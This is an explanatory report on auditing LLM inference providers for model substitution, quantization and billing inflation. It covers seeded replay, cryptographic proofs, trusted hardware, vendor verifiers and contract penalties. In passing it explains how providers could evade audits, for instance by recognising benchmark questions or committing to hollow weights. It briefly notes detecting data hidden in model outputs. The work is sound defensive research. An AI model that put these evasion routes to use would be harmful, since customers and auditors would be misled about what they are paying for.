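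This test takes 40 requests and doesn't require a copy of the model. If a provider recognised the request for a longer answer and stopped padding that answer, it would look more suspicious, because the increase would be even smaller. To avoid detection, it would have to stop padding its answer to the ordinary question, which looks like any other customer's.

The audit's detection rate averaged 85.1% across the five kinds of padding, the four models and shares of padded requests ranging from 0% to 100%. It rose to 94.4% with 50 questions instead of 20. The rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues, which needs a trusted copy of the model, reached 71.7%. False positives averaged below 2%, but the rate was 7.3% for Qwen3-32B when its system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant."

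Chen and colleagues then tested 15 real services that sell access to OpenAI's models, and flagged seven. This is weaker evidence of padding than it may seem, because six of the seven scored exactly 3, the lowest total that leads to a flag. The flags also depended strongly on the model. None of the four services that sold GPT-4o-mini was flagged, but six of the eight that sold GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4-mini were. The newer models may respond less to a request for more text. The researchers set the threshold of 0.6 using open-weight models, and they list no results from OpenAI's own API to show how GPT-5.4 normally behaves.

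A flag shows that a service's answers grew less than expected when the auditor asked for more, but not why, or whether anyone intended to overcharge. A provider may add instructions because it thinks customers prefer thorough answers, although Chen and colleagues count this as inflation if the provider doesn't disclose it. A customer who gets a flag could run the same 20 questions on the lab's own API and compare the bills.

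### More computation than the answer is worth

Models often do better on difficult questions if they reason for longer, or if the provider generates several answers and picks the best or most common one. The customer pays for all of this computation, called test-time compute. Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) show in *Test-Time Compute Games* why even an honest provider may use too much of it.

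In their example, a provider can answer a set of questions with 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25, or with 90% accuracy for $1. It charges its cost plus 25%, and the customer values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents.

| | Less computation | More computation |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the answers to the customer | $1.40 | $1.80 |
| Price | $0.31 | $1.25 |
| What the customer gains | $1.09 | $0.55 |
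| The provider's profit | $0.06 | $0.25 |

The only competitor's best offer would give the customer a gain of $0.38, so the customer chooses this provider either way. The provider therefore uses more computation, which quadruples its profit but halves the customer's gain. Their combined gain falls by $0.35.

The researchers simulated a market in which nine providers answered mathematics questions by generating several answers and picking the best. The combined gain of customers and providers was 16% below the maximum. With three providers of reasoning models, it was only about 0.6% below, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the market.

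One proposal is an auction in which each provider bids a quality and a price. The provider whose bid leaves the customer the most value after payment wins, and it is paid the value of its answers minus what the runner-up would have left the customer. A provider therefore profits most by choosing the amount of computation that maximizes value minus cost. In the example, the provider would choose less computation, and its answers would be worth $1.40. The runner-up could leave the customer a gain of $0.50 by charging only its cost, so the winner would be paid $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90 and make a profit of $0.65. The customer would gain $0.50, slightly less than before, so the whole benefit would go to the provider.

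Customers did better in the simulations. In the market with nine providers, the auction raised their gain by 29% and reduced the number of answers generated per question from 16 to 2. But like the mechanism by Cao and colleagues, the auction leaves the customer with only the value of the second-best offer, which providers could collude to lower. Someone also has to measure the quality of the answers.

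Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) show in *Strategic Self-Consistency* that even if a provider publishes every answer it generated and its rule for when to stop, this doesn't prove that it needed to generate them all.

### What seeded replay can check on a bill

Seeded replay would catch false splits of the visible text, because Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR score compares tokens, not words. If the seed leads to "Dam" and the provider logged "Da", the replay shows a mismatch at that position, even if "Da" was a plausible choice. The auditor needs the logged tokens, since the text alone doesn't show how the model split it. The auditor also has to check the number of logged tokens against the bill, because a provider could log two tokens and charge for four.

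Replay would also catch invented reasoning, but only if the auditor gets the complete hidden text as tokens, with the seed that produced it. Filler would fail the replay because the model wouldn't have generated those tokens. The model generates a token to mark the end of its reasoning, so the replay would show if the provider had added text after that point. The customer doesn't need to see the reasoning if an independent auditor can examine it in confidence. For providers that won't show the reasoning to anyone, Guo and colleagues aim to verify token counts with cryptographic proofs.

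Padding is harder to catch. A replay exposes a hidden instruction to write at length, like any other hidden instruction, only if the auditor reconstructs the prompt instead of copying it from the provider's log. If the provider changed the model's weights to make it write more, an ordinary replay could detect the change.

For test-time compute, the specification has to state the reasoning effort, the maximum number of answers and the rule for when to stop. If it also assigns a seed to each answer in order, the auditor can replay the answers and check whether the provider stopped when it should have. But if the specification lets the provider decide how much computation to use, replay can show that the provider did the work it charged for, but not whether that work was worth the price.

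### Paying for quality instead of length

A customer could avoid these problems by paying for quality instead of tokens. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) proposes that the customer score each answer automatically and pay according to the score. Extra tokens would then cost the provider money and earn it nothing unless they improved the answer.

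The simplest version suits programming tasks, where an answer either passes a set of tests or fails. The customer pays $t$ for a pass and nothing for a failure. Suppose the good model costs $\Delta c$ more per answer than a cheaper one and raises the pass rate by $\Delta p$. The provider will use the good model if its additional income, $t\,\Delta p$, covers the additional cost:

$$t \ge \frac{\Delta c}{\Delta p}$$

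If the better model costs the provider 2 cents more per answer and passes 80% of the time instead of 60%, the customer has to pay at least 10 cents per pass, or 8 cents per answer on average, to make the provider use it. If the cheaper model passes 70% of the time, the minimum doubles to 20 cents per pass. The closer the two models are in quality, the more the customer has to pay.

Saig and colleagues found this effect in real data for three sizes of CodeLlama, an open-weight programming model. The contract cost more for a set of easy problems than for a set of harder ones, because the models' pass rates were closer together on the easy problems. A customer usually doesn't know the provider's costs, and allowing for this uncertainty raised the payment by about 15%.

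For conversations, the researchers used GPT-4 to score answers from 1 to 10. They looked for the contract that minimised the customer's largest possible payment without ever paying less for a higher score. The best contract paid nothing for the worst answers, a basic fee for most and a bonus for the best. Both experiments used benchmark questions and models from 2023, and real requests are more varied and often harder to score.

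These contracts can cost more than an audit. In the earlier example, a request cost 3.5 cents and a cheaper model saved the provider 2 cents. With pass rates of 80% and 60%, a quality contract would cost the customer 8 cents per answer, more than twice the original price, while replaying 1% of the traffic would add a fraction of a percent to the computing bill. The contract costs more because it relies on rewards alone to make honesty profitable, whereas an audit can also rely on penalties. A quality contract makes more sense when the customer can test the answers cheaply and has no access to the provider's logs, or when the customer cares about the result and not about which model produced it.

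## How can a model with secret weights be audited?

Seeded replay needs a trusted copy of the model, but the most capable models are closed, so customers of GPT-6 Astra or Claude have no copy on which to replay an answer. Song adds that they also lack the full prompt and the seed. A lab could reveal a seed without losing much, but revealing its weights would give away its main asset.

There are four ways to audit a closed model. The lab can give one outsider access to the weights, prove how close its logits were to those of a reference model, prove the computation cryptographically, or run the model on chips that report what they are running.

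### An auditor with access to the weights

A lab could give an auditing firm a copy of the weights, or let the firm's staff work on machines in the lab's building. The auditor would pick logged requests at random, replay them and publish only the scores. Token-DiFR and exact replay would work as they do for open models, at the same low cost.

If the auditor keeps a copy of the weights, thieves have a second place to steal them from. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which fits on a single disk. The auditor would need security as good as the lab's and a new copy after every update.

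If the auditor visits instead, the weights stay where they are, but the lab controls the machines and could load a different model for the visit. To make this difficult, the lab publishes a fingerprint of its weights in advance, and customers supply the answers to check. If the lab had served customers a cheaper model and loaded that one for the auditor, the fingerprint wouldn't match. If it loaded the model it had published the fingerprint for, the replay wouldn't reproduce the customers' answers.

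Customers still have to trust the auditor, because nobody else can repeat the test. They also have to let the auditor read their requests, unless it tests only requests it sent itself.

Guo and colleagues rule this approach out for commercial models because they require that only the provider know the parameters or the architecture. That requirement is a judgement about what labs will accept, and some labs already allow more access. OpenAI, for example, lets Microsoft sell its closed models from the Azure cloud. Microsoft is a business partner, not a neutral auditor, but the arrangement shows that a lab can share access to its weights under contract.

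### Proving the distance from a reference model

In IMMACULATE, the system that Guo and colleagues designed, the weights never leave the provider. The auditor learns only how far the served model's logits were from those of a reference model:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision version of its model. This is the reference.
2. While answering a request, the server records the logits behind each choice it makes. It sends the customer a commitment to them along with the answer and the token count.
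3. The auditor, who has posed as an ordinary customer, reveals itself and asks for a proof.
4. The provider runs the reference model over the same answer and proves three things: the tokens follow from the recorded logits, the token count is right, and the distances between the recorded logits and the reference model's are as stated.

In the last step, the reference model has to use the server's token at every position. As in a replay, this stops a small rounding difference from changing the rest of the text. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, also have to use the same sub-networks as the server.

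The main measure of distance is the total variation between the two sets of probabilities that the logits imply:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|p_i - p_i^*\right|$$

Here $p_i$ is the served model's probability for token $i$ and $p_i^*$ is the reference model's. In the earlier three-token example, the real model gave A, B and C probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%, while the quantized version gave them 65%, 27% and 8%, so the distance is about 0.08.

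Distances above 0.1 are rare when the provider is honest. Guo and colleagues measured how often they occur with ordinary 16-bit numbers (BF16), an 8-bit format (FP8) and a smaller model from the same family.

| Promised model | Positions above 0.1, honest BF16 | Positions above 0.1, FP8 | Positions above 0.1, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
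| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.007% | 1.6% | Not tested |

An honest 600-token answer from Llama-3 70B would contain such a position about one time in ten, whereas an FP8 answer would contain about ten on average.

The auditor flags an answer if the number of positions above one threshold exceeds a second threshold. To set these thresholds, the provider first runs both the honest and the 8-bit version on a fixed set of questions inside an enclave, a part of a chip that shields a program even from the machine's owner. The auditor then chooses the pair of thresholds that catches at least 5% of the 8-bit answers with the fewest expected false positives. On other questions, the test caught over 40% of answers from a smaller model but sometimes only 1.3% of FP8 answers, so the auditor needs thousands of audits.

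For everyday requests, the server can store only the numbers of the top candidates instead of all the logits, which takes about 1 KB per token even for the largest open models. Most of the overhead comes from the proof. In the tests, Guo and colleagues ran the reference model in 32-bit arithmetic on an ordinary processor, inside an enclave built with Intel's TDX technology, instead of generating a cryptographic proof. Customers of the tested version therefore have to trust Intel, and the claim that IMMACULATE works without trusted hardware applies only to the GPUs. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the enclave, but Guo and colleagues expect it to add substantially more overhead and didn't measure it.

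They also didn't test the system on inflated bills, but they argue that reporting extra tokens amounts to running a different model with extra steps, so the same proof should expose it. This is plausible, since the proof has to reproduce the token count from the recorded choices.

### Proving the whole computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. For a closed model, the provider would publish a commitment to its weights and then prove that the committed weights produce a given answer from a given prompt. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights.

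Checking can be much cheaper than computing. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, so suppose a server claims that $Y = WX$, where $W$ holds the weights. Instead of repeating the multiplication, an auditor can draw a random row of numbers $r$ and test whether

$$rY = (rW)X$$

Computing each side only requires multiplying a row by a matrix, which is far less work than multiplying two matrices. If $Y$ is wrong, the two sides almost certainly differ. Lim and Yong point out that this test, known as Freivalds' check, requires access to $W$. When $W$ is secret, the provider must run the random test itself and prove that it used the committed weights. Most proof systems for language models combine similar random tests with lookup tables for the steps that aren't multiplications.

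The early systems were slow. Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* cites figures for zkLLM, a 2024 system that needed 388 seconds per query for Llama-2-7B and about 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), also aims to let providers prove their answers without revealing the model's parameters. Its system took about 22 seconds on a CPU for GPT-2, a much smaller model.

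Since then, the cost has fallen a lot. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved the computation of all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B for a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and one for a request of this length costs 6.4 cents. A dishonest answer has practically no chance of passing, so 29 random audits would have a 95% chance of catching a provider that cheats on 10% of its requests. For requests of this length, those audits would cost less than $2 in total, though proofs for a larger model would cost more.

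Generating proofs is still slow without a GPU. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) tested a published prover on a CPU alone and measured 57 tokens per minute for a model with only 0.27 billion parameters.

Sable isn't suitable for closed models yet, because its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal all of them.

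Anthropic's FlashProve, from the same month, does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it proved the output of Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, at about 111 tokens per second on one GPU, with an 18.8 MB proof per request. Song reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as a server with eight GPUs takes to read in the same text.

FlashProve checks less than these figures suggest. By default, a proof covers a single token, the most likely one after a passage of 1,024 tokens. Another option covers every token of an answer but applies a looser test. The system doesn't check random sampling or detect when the provider has cut an answer short. These details come from Solberg, whose own system covers whole answers, including sampling.

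### Exact proofs need a different model

Exact proofs don't work well with floating-point rounding, so both FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses only integers. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same most likely token as the BF16 model at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. The loss on actual tasks can be small. Integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

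The provider also has to serve the integer version to its customers, because otherwise the proof would apply to a different model from the one they used. Solberg wrote a server that runs the integer version. With 32 requests at a time, it generated text at 79% of the speed of an ordinary 8-bit server, and it was 2.7 times slower at processing prompts.

If a provider keeps serving the ordinary model and uses the integer version only for proofs, Song explains, the two versions will eventually choose different tokens when the top candidates are nearly tied, and an honest provider won't be able to prove its answer. The auditor would have to excuse some failures, which a cheater could exploit. Each failure also leaks a little information about the model's secret activations.

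### Proving only part of the computation

A provider can save work by proving only the steps an auditor picks, as long as it commits to all the steps before learning which ones those are. In NanoZK, Wang proves each layer separately, so several machines can work at once, and links the proofs with hashes so that the output of one layer must be the input to the next. However, Wang measured complete layers only for very small models, and projects that proving GPT-2 one layer after another would take about 14 minutes even with a GPU.

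Lim and Yong worked with the largest model, Llama-2-70B. They proved five of the 163 pieces of its computation in 21 minutes, and a verifier without the weights checked the proof in 46 seconds. But running the integer version of the model took another 13.5 hours, for a text of at most eight tokens. They also don't claim that their prototype hides the weights.

Combining several requests in one proof reduced the time per request. For the small model TinyLlama, twelve requests took 182 seconds together, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds separately. But all twelve share one random selection of pieces, so they count as a single audit for deterrence.

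*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) replaces the proof of each step with a random check. The server commits to every internal value it computed. The auditor then picks a random path from the output back to the input, and the server reveals the values along it. The auditor checks whether each value follows from the ones that feed into it. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes.

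The method assumes that two models with noticeably different outputs must also differ in their internal values. According to the Arbitrum Foundation, none of the attacks the researchers tried produced false values that passed the check, across millions of paths. The foundation isn't neutral, since it promotes a blockchain that settles disputes in a similar way. The auditor also needs the weights along a path to check it, so repeated audits of a closed model would probably reveal more and more of it unless further cryptography hid the weights.

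Song's FlashProve-Next is the most ambitious attempt to audit closed models. The provider serves its ordinary floating-point model and later proves a random sample of the computation in zero knowledge, without revealing the weights. Each sampled step must be correct to within the rounding error expected for that step. In tests on five models, none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix multiplications failed.

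With Song's default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, and still pass the audit every time. Lowering this limit on undetected cheating to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. Song chose the defaults because common forms of cheating, such as using a smaller model for a whole answer, affect nearly all of the computation. He also describes an unusual trick that could save about 70% of the work of processing a prompt without detection, although nobody has measured its effect on the answers. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, so the method is still far from handling a model the size of the leading commercial ones.

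### Trusted hardware

Some processors and GPUs can run a program in an enclave and produce a report on it, called an attestation. The report contains a hash of the software that the enclave loaded, and the chip signs it with a key that only a genuine chip should have. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software the provider promised to run. If this software also checks the hash of the weights, the customer knows which model is running without seeing the weights.

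Cai and colleagues measured how much the enclave slows Llama-3-8B on an NVIDIA H100. Throughput fell by 15% with a single request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 requests at once, which is closer to a busy service. The first token took 9% to 16% longer to appear. Guo and colleagues cite another study that found an overhead of about 20%. Even that is a small overhead, given that the attestation covers every answer and so leaves the provider no unaudited requests to cheat on.

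Cai and colleagues mention enclaves on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips, but Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium don't support these protocols. A hash is also useful to a customer only if someone has inspected the software it was computed from. Cai and colleagues therefore think the serving software would have to be open source, and customers would need a way to verify the hash of the model.

The more serious problem is that the provider owns the machine. Customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer to protect its keys, and trust the chip to withstand someone who can open the server. In October 2025, academic researchers presented WireTap, an attack that uses an inexpensive device attached to a server's memory to extract the key that signs attestations for SGX, an older type of Intel enclave. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for software that never ran in an enclave. Later that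 month, a related attack extended the method to TDX, the technology that Guo and colleagues used. An anonymous reseller might be more willing to tamper with its own servers than a large cloud company, which would risk its reputation.

In Jin and colleagues' design, the model runs at full speed on ordinary GPUs, and an enclave on one of the provider's ordinary processors later recomputes only the groups of layers that the customer picks. The weights never leave the provider, and the enclave only has to hold a few layers at a time.

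This design is weak at low numerical precision. With 16-bit arithmetic, the GPU's and the enclave's results normally differed so much that Jin and colleagues could hide harmful changes to the model's internal values among the differences. With 32-bit arithmetic, the differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and such changes stood out. The researchers therefore recommend at least 32 bits for checking answers, which is more than most commercial services use. They add that finding a change that can be hidden takes time, so a provider would struggle to do it while a customer waits for an answer. At lower precision, an enclave could still detect cruder cheating, such as the use of a smaller model.

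### Comparing the four routes

| Route | Cost | What customers have to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor with access to the weights | A fifth to a third of the generation cost for each audited answer, plus security | The auditor's honesty and its protection of the weights | Outsiders can't repeat the test |
| IMMACULATE | Up to about 1% of throughput, plus 400 to 900 times the generation time for each audited answer | An honest auditor and, in the tested version, Intel's enclave | Catches few single 8-bit answers, so it needs thousands of audits |
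| Zero-knowledge proofs | Tens of times the computation for a full proof of each audited answer | The cryptography and the software that implements it | Full proofs need an integer model, and sampled proofs leave gaps |
| Trusted hardware | About 3% to 20% of throughput, on all answers | The chip's manufacturer, and that nobody has tampered with the machine | Few types of chip support it, and physical attacks have worked |

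For a lab that wants to start now, a visiting auditor and trusted hardware are the most realistic choices, because neither requires a change to the model. The two also work well together, since an auditor can inspect the software whose hash the chip reports. Zero-knowledge proofs would require the least trust, but nobody has yet used them on a busy service with a leading closed model.

### What a commitment leaves unproved

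Any audit has to start from a commitment or some other record of which model the provider promised. If the model is open, anyone can check a published fingerprint by downloading the weights and recomputing it. Customers of a closed model can't do this, so they can't tell which model the fingerprint belongs to. Lim and Yong write that a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name". A lab could therefore publish the fingerprint of a cheap model under the name of an expensive one, serve the cheap model, and pass every audit.

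Someone therefore has to connect the fingerprint to the advertised model. An evaluator with access to the weights could compute the tested model's fingerprint and publish it with the results. An evaluator without access could run its tests through the API and demand proofs for a random sample of the answers. Customers could then compare the fingerprint in the evaluator's report with the one in their own audits. The lab would have to publish a new fingerprint after every update, so customers would also notice when the model changed.

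The fingerprint also has to cover more than the weights, or a provider could add hidden instructions without changing the fingerprint. In IMMACULATE, the provider commits to a reference model. Song's scheme also has the provider commit to the number formats, the sampling rule and the hidden prompts.

A server can produce a valid proof even when the model is broken. In Lim and Yong's first attempt to convert TinyLlama to integers, rounding was so coarse that the model wrote nonsense. A proof would still have confirmed that the server ran this version correctly. After they fixed the problem, the integer version's most likely token still differed from the original's at about 15% of positions. They recommend that providers publish such measurements for each registered model.

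A commitment also doesn't show how much computation an answer took. Lim and Yong cite an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to secret weights chosen so that the model's equations are trivial to compute. The model nominally has the advertised size and its proofs are valid, but it costs far less to run. An evaluator would probably notice that such a model performs badly. If it did perform well, customers would get good answers but pay for computation that never took place.

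## How do audits change what labs, providers and customers can trust?

Since 2025, at least three labs have published tests for the companies that run their open-weight models, and OpenRouter has begun to send less traffic to providers that score badly. These tests measure how a service behaves and don't replay past answers with a seed, but they show who has a reason to check providers, how providers react, and how a test can wrongly flag an honest provider.

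### Labs and the providers of their open models

When a company runs an open-weight model badly, users may blame the lab that made it. In 2025, users told the Chinese lab Moonshot AI that its model Kimi K2 made unreliable tool calls. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request, such as a database query, and other software carries it out. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to a provider and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own API.

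Moonshot checks whether the provider's model calls a tool on the same requests as its own. If $N_p$ is the number of requests on which the provider's model calls a tool, $N_m$ the number for Moonshot's API, and $B$ the number on which both do, the similarity score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2B}{N_p + N_m}$$

The test also measures schema accuracy, the share of tool calls that are in the required format. These are some of the results for one version of K2 in November 2025:

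| Service | Requests with a tool call | Schema accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own API | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | At least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% | At least 80% |
| Standard vLLM software | 1,325 | 76% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% | 51% |

Moonshot set the pass mark for similarity at 80% because its own API scored only about 84% in repeated runs. Ten of the 12 outside providers passed. Four of those ten had a schema accuracy of 72% to 73%, close to the results for the standard versions of vLLM and SGLang, another open-source serving program. These four may have had good copies of the weights but probably installed the standard software without guided encoding, which blocks tokens that would break the required format.

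The similarity score is coarse. For the reasoning model K2 Thinking, Moonshot's API called a tool on 1,958 of 4,000 requests, and the pass mark was 73%. The provider Chutes called a tool on 3,657, almost twice as many, and still scored 68%. A model that called a tool on every request would have scored about 66%. A test like this can detect badly configured services, but it would probably miss a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit weights.

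Some of the test conversations also put outside providers at a disadvantage. Earlier tool calls in a K2 conversation should have IDs in a certain form, but some in the test did not. Moonshot's API had generated these malformed IDs, and it corrected them automatically before passing a conversation to the model. Other providers didn't know to do this, so their models could copy the malformed IDs and fail. Moonshot has since corrected the test data. If fines had depended on the earlier results, providers could have been fined for failures caused by a quirk of Moonshot's own service.

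### How providers responded

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer used Moonshot's test to debug K2's tool calls in vLLM. It advises users to download newer versions of K2's prompt templates, so part of the solution lay in files that came with the model.

Providers also improve without a penalty. *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) compares two rounds of tests of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Providers differed widely six days after the release, but much less a month later. Clark, who writes for the marketplace OpenRouter, doesn't believe that any of its providers ever lowered quality on purpose. But in the Hacker News thread *Kimi vendor verifier*, the operator of another marketplace, Glama, reports having removed all outside providers because some were "obviously lying about their quantization". Neither presents evidence of what the providers intended.

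Moonshot released a broader test with its model Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, it blames wrong sampling settings for many of the odd benchmark results users had reported. The test first checks that the provider enforces the right settings. It then covers images, tool calls, programming and a mathematics contest with very long answers. Long answers can expose quantization damage and KV cache bugs that don't show up in short ones. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives providers early access to new models and has promised a public leaderboard.

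According to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, a provider passes the check on settings only if it rejects requests with a non-default temperature. A provider that complies will therefore also refuse requests at temperature zero, the only ones an outsider can replay without a seed.

### Other public tests

MiniMax, another Chinese lab, publishes a similar test for its own models. One check is whether the model answers in a less common language when asked to. In January 2026, MiniMax-M2.1 did so 90% of the time with the right top-k setting and 60% without it, so the check can reveal a wrong setting that the provider didn't disclose. MiniMax's guide recommends a schema accuracy of at least 98%, but its own service scored 95.59% with one model in April 2026. MiniMax named outside providers in its results until February 2026, but its later tables cover only its own service.

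OpenAI offers a script that checks tool calls and response formats for gpt-oss. Kundel (2025), in *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, calls it a smoke test and warns that passing it doesn't guarantee full accuracy. Willison (2025) had called for a standard set of tests that customers could run themselves, noting that a full benchmark suite can cost a lot in tokens.

In August, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index that compares each provider with a reference copy of the model on tool calls, difficult academic questions and long documents. The company runs the reference from the official weights on its own servers, so it doesn't depend on a lab's API. Most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. With gpt-oss-120b, some scored 22% on the tool-calling test, compared with 37% for the reference. Some providers of GLM-5.2 scored half the reference or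 less on the academic questions, because their limits on answer length cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. A provider can state such a limit openly, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean it broke a promise.

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists the GPUs, software versions and launch settings of each reference copy, so anyone with the hardware can repeat the comparison. Each result has a date, because a provider can change its service the next day.

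### A lab's own servers

A lab that replays its own logs doesn't have to worry about false seeds or bribed auditors. It has the weights, seeds and settings, and a false alarm wastes some engineering time but doesn't lead to a fine. Karvonen and colleagues present their method partly as quality control for providers, and their software works with vLLM.

Replay could have helped find the faults that took Anthropic weeks to find in 2025, because a server that wrongly drops the most likely token often outputs one that doesn't match the seed. A program can also calculate the score without anyone reading the conversation, which helps where privacy rules limit engineers' access to users' data.

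An audit can miss a bug that the trusted copy shares. For example, if both servers use the same faulty compiler, they can make the same mistake and the replay will match. Matching hardware makes cheating easier to detect, but an engineer looking for bugs should also replay some answers on a different type of chip with different software, even though this makes the comparison noisier.

Karvonen and colleagues also mention research on using the same method to detect data that someone has hidden in a model's outputs.

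### Marketplaces and resellers

A marketplace can penalize a provider without going to court, by sending it fewer customers. Its rules also determine what providers have to promise. OpenRouter lists five conditions for applying:

- a compatible API
- a list of models with prices and limits
- monthly invoicing
- a published privacy policy
- a company email address

OpenRouter's *For providers* lets providers leave a model's numerical precision undeclared. OpenRouter tests new endpoints before they go live and may hide those that stop working. Neither a declared precision nor these checks are evidence of which model the provider runs.

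OpenRouter also ranks providers by quality for requests that include tools. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) describes a ranking based on speed, the share of tool calls with errors, and two benchmarks: graduate-level science questions and simulated conversations with airline customers. For each benchmark, OpenRouter sets a cutoff two standard deviations below the median score of a model's providers over roughly the first three weeks. If the median is 80 and the standard deviation is 3, a provider that scores below 74 moves down the list and gets fewer requests. The benchmark scores are public. *Auto Exacto* also reports that an earlier version, with providers picked by hand, raised scores on two tool-calling benchmarks by 10% to 20%.

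This penalty depends on how a provider performs relative to its competitors. If most providers of a model had the same fault in the first weeks, the median would reflect it. Both benchmarks are public, so a provider could recognise the questions and answer them with the real model. The error rate is harder to manipulate because it comes from customers' own requests, but a smaller model can also write tool calls in the right format. Customers who sort providers by price bypass the ranking.

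Resellers that hide their source are harder to check, because a customer who doesn't know which company ran a request can't ask that company for a log. If the reseller passed on a receipt signed by the provider, with a fingerprint of the prompt as the provider received it, the customer could see who answered and whether the reseller had added or removed text. Some resellers would refuse to pass on receipts, because a customer who knows the source can buy from it directly. A large customer or marketplace could refuse to deal with those resellers.

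### What a signed log would prove in a dispute

*Cryptographically Verifiable Inference Chain for AI Agent Computational Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for such receipts. Each entry names the model and includes a fingerprint of its weights and architecture, a fingerprint of the output, the time, a signature, and either a report from trusted hardware or a zero-knowledge proof. The required fields don't include a seed, so an auditor would need additional records for a seeded replay.

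Suppose a customer has a signed receipt that includes the seed, and replaying the request doesn't reproduce the answer. The signature shows that the provider issued this answer and promised this specification. The failed replay is evidence that the answer didn't follow from the specification. Neither shows that the provider knew about the mismatch or that the customer lost money.

A customer can also make an honest provider look guilty by reporting only the tests that failed. If the customer tests 500 honest answers separately, at a false positive rate of 1%, about five will fail. A judge who doesn't know about the other 495 could take those five as strong evidence of cheating. The contract should state how to pick the sample, where to set the threshold and who repeats a failed test. If the provider recorded the batch sizes, an exact replay could settle the dispute without statistics.

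Receipts also protect providers. A customer may blame a poor answer on a secretly quantized model when it came from the promised model, and a successful replay would support the provider. This is especially useful for a small company that customers have no other reason to trust.

### Who keeps the log

The auditor needs the full text of a request to replay it, but many customers want the provider to delete that text. OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) turns prompt logging off by default. Customers who turn it on also allow OpenRouter to sell their content in anonymized form, which is a major drawback of using these logs for audits.

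The customer could keep the log instead of the provider. With each answer, the provider would send the tokens, the seed, the settings and a signature, then delete its own copy. It could encrypt hidden reasoning and system prompts so that only the auditor can read them. In a dispute, the customer would hand over the file, and the signature would show that nobody had altered it. Since every customer would receive these files, the provider couldn't tell who had kept them, so it would risk detection if it cheated any customer.

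This works for complaints, but random audits need a sample of everyone's traffic. Customers would have to agree to release any request the auditor selects, and some, such as hospitals and law firms, may be unable to. For those customers, the auditor could run the replay in an enclave that releases only the score.

If the provider keeps the log, it has to tell customers that it does so partly for audits, and set a deletion date that leaves the auditor time to choose its sample. The provider can keep the commitments permanently, since they don't reveal the text.

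### Who could impose the penalty

Penalties in existing contracts may be much weaker than deterrence requires. In its enterprise agreement, OpenRouter promises that its service will work as documented. If it doesn't, OpenRouter must correct the fault within 60 days, or the customer may leave and recover prepaid fees for the rest of the term. The customer gets nothing back for the months before it noticed the fault. The agreement also limits damages to the previous 12 months' fees. It states that the companies running the models are not OpenRouter's subcontractors, so a customer who received the wrong model would probably have to pursue the provider under the provider's own terms.

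Customers on OpenRouter's standard terms give up class actions and must take most disputes to arbitration. Few people would start a case over answers that cost a few cents each.

A large customer could negotiate a fine, but courts might not enforce it. New York law, which governs OpenRouter's agreement, generally doesn't let a contract impose a fine far out of proportion to the likely loss. In the earlier example of a 3.5-cent request, with 1% of requests checked, the fine had to be above $2.22 for each dishonest answer found.

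A refund based on the sample may be easier to defend. If the auditor checks 1% of requests, each dishonest answer it finds represents about 100 across all requests, so the provider would refund 100 times 3.5 cents, or $3.50. That refund is enough to deter cheating in the example, and total refunds can never exceed what the customer paid. But at a false positive rate of 1%, an honest provider would refund about 1% of its revenue unless it could appeal.

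Consumer protection law might also apply. The US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, which could include selling one model under another's name. The regulator doesn't have to prove intent, which suits the evidence that audits produce. However, it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this general ban. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices covers sales to consumers, so it wouldn't help a business that buys access for its own products.

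### Outside evaluators

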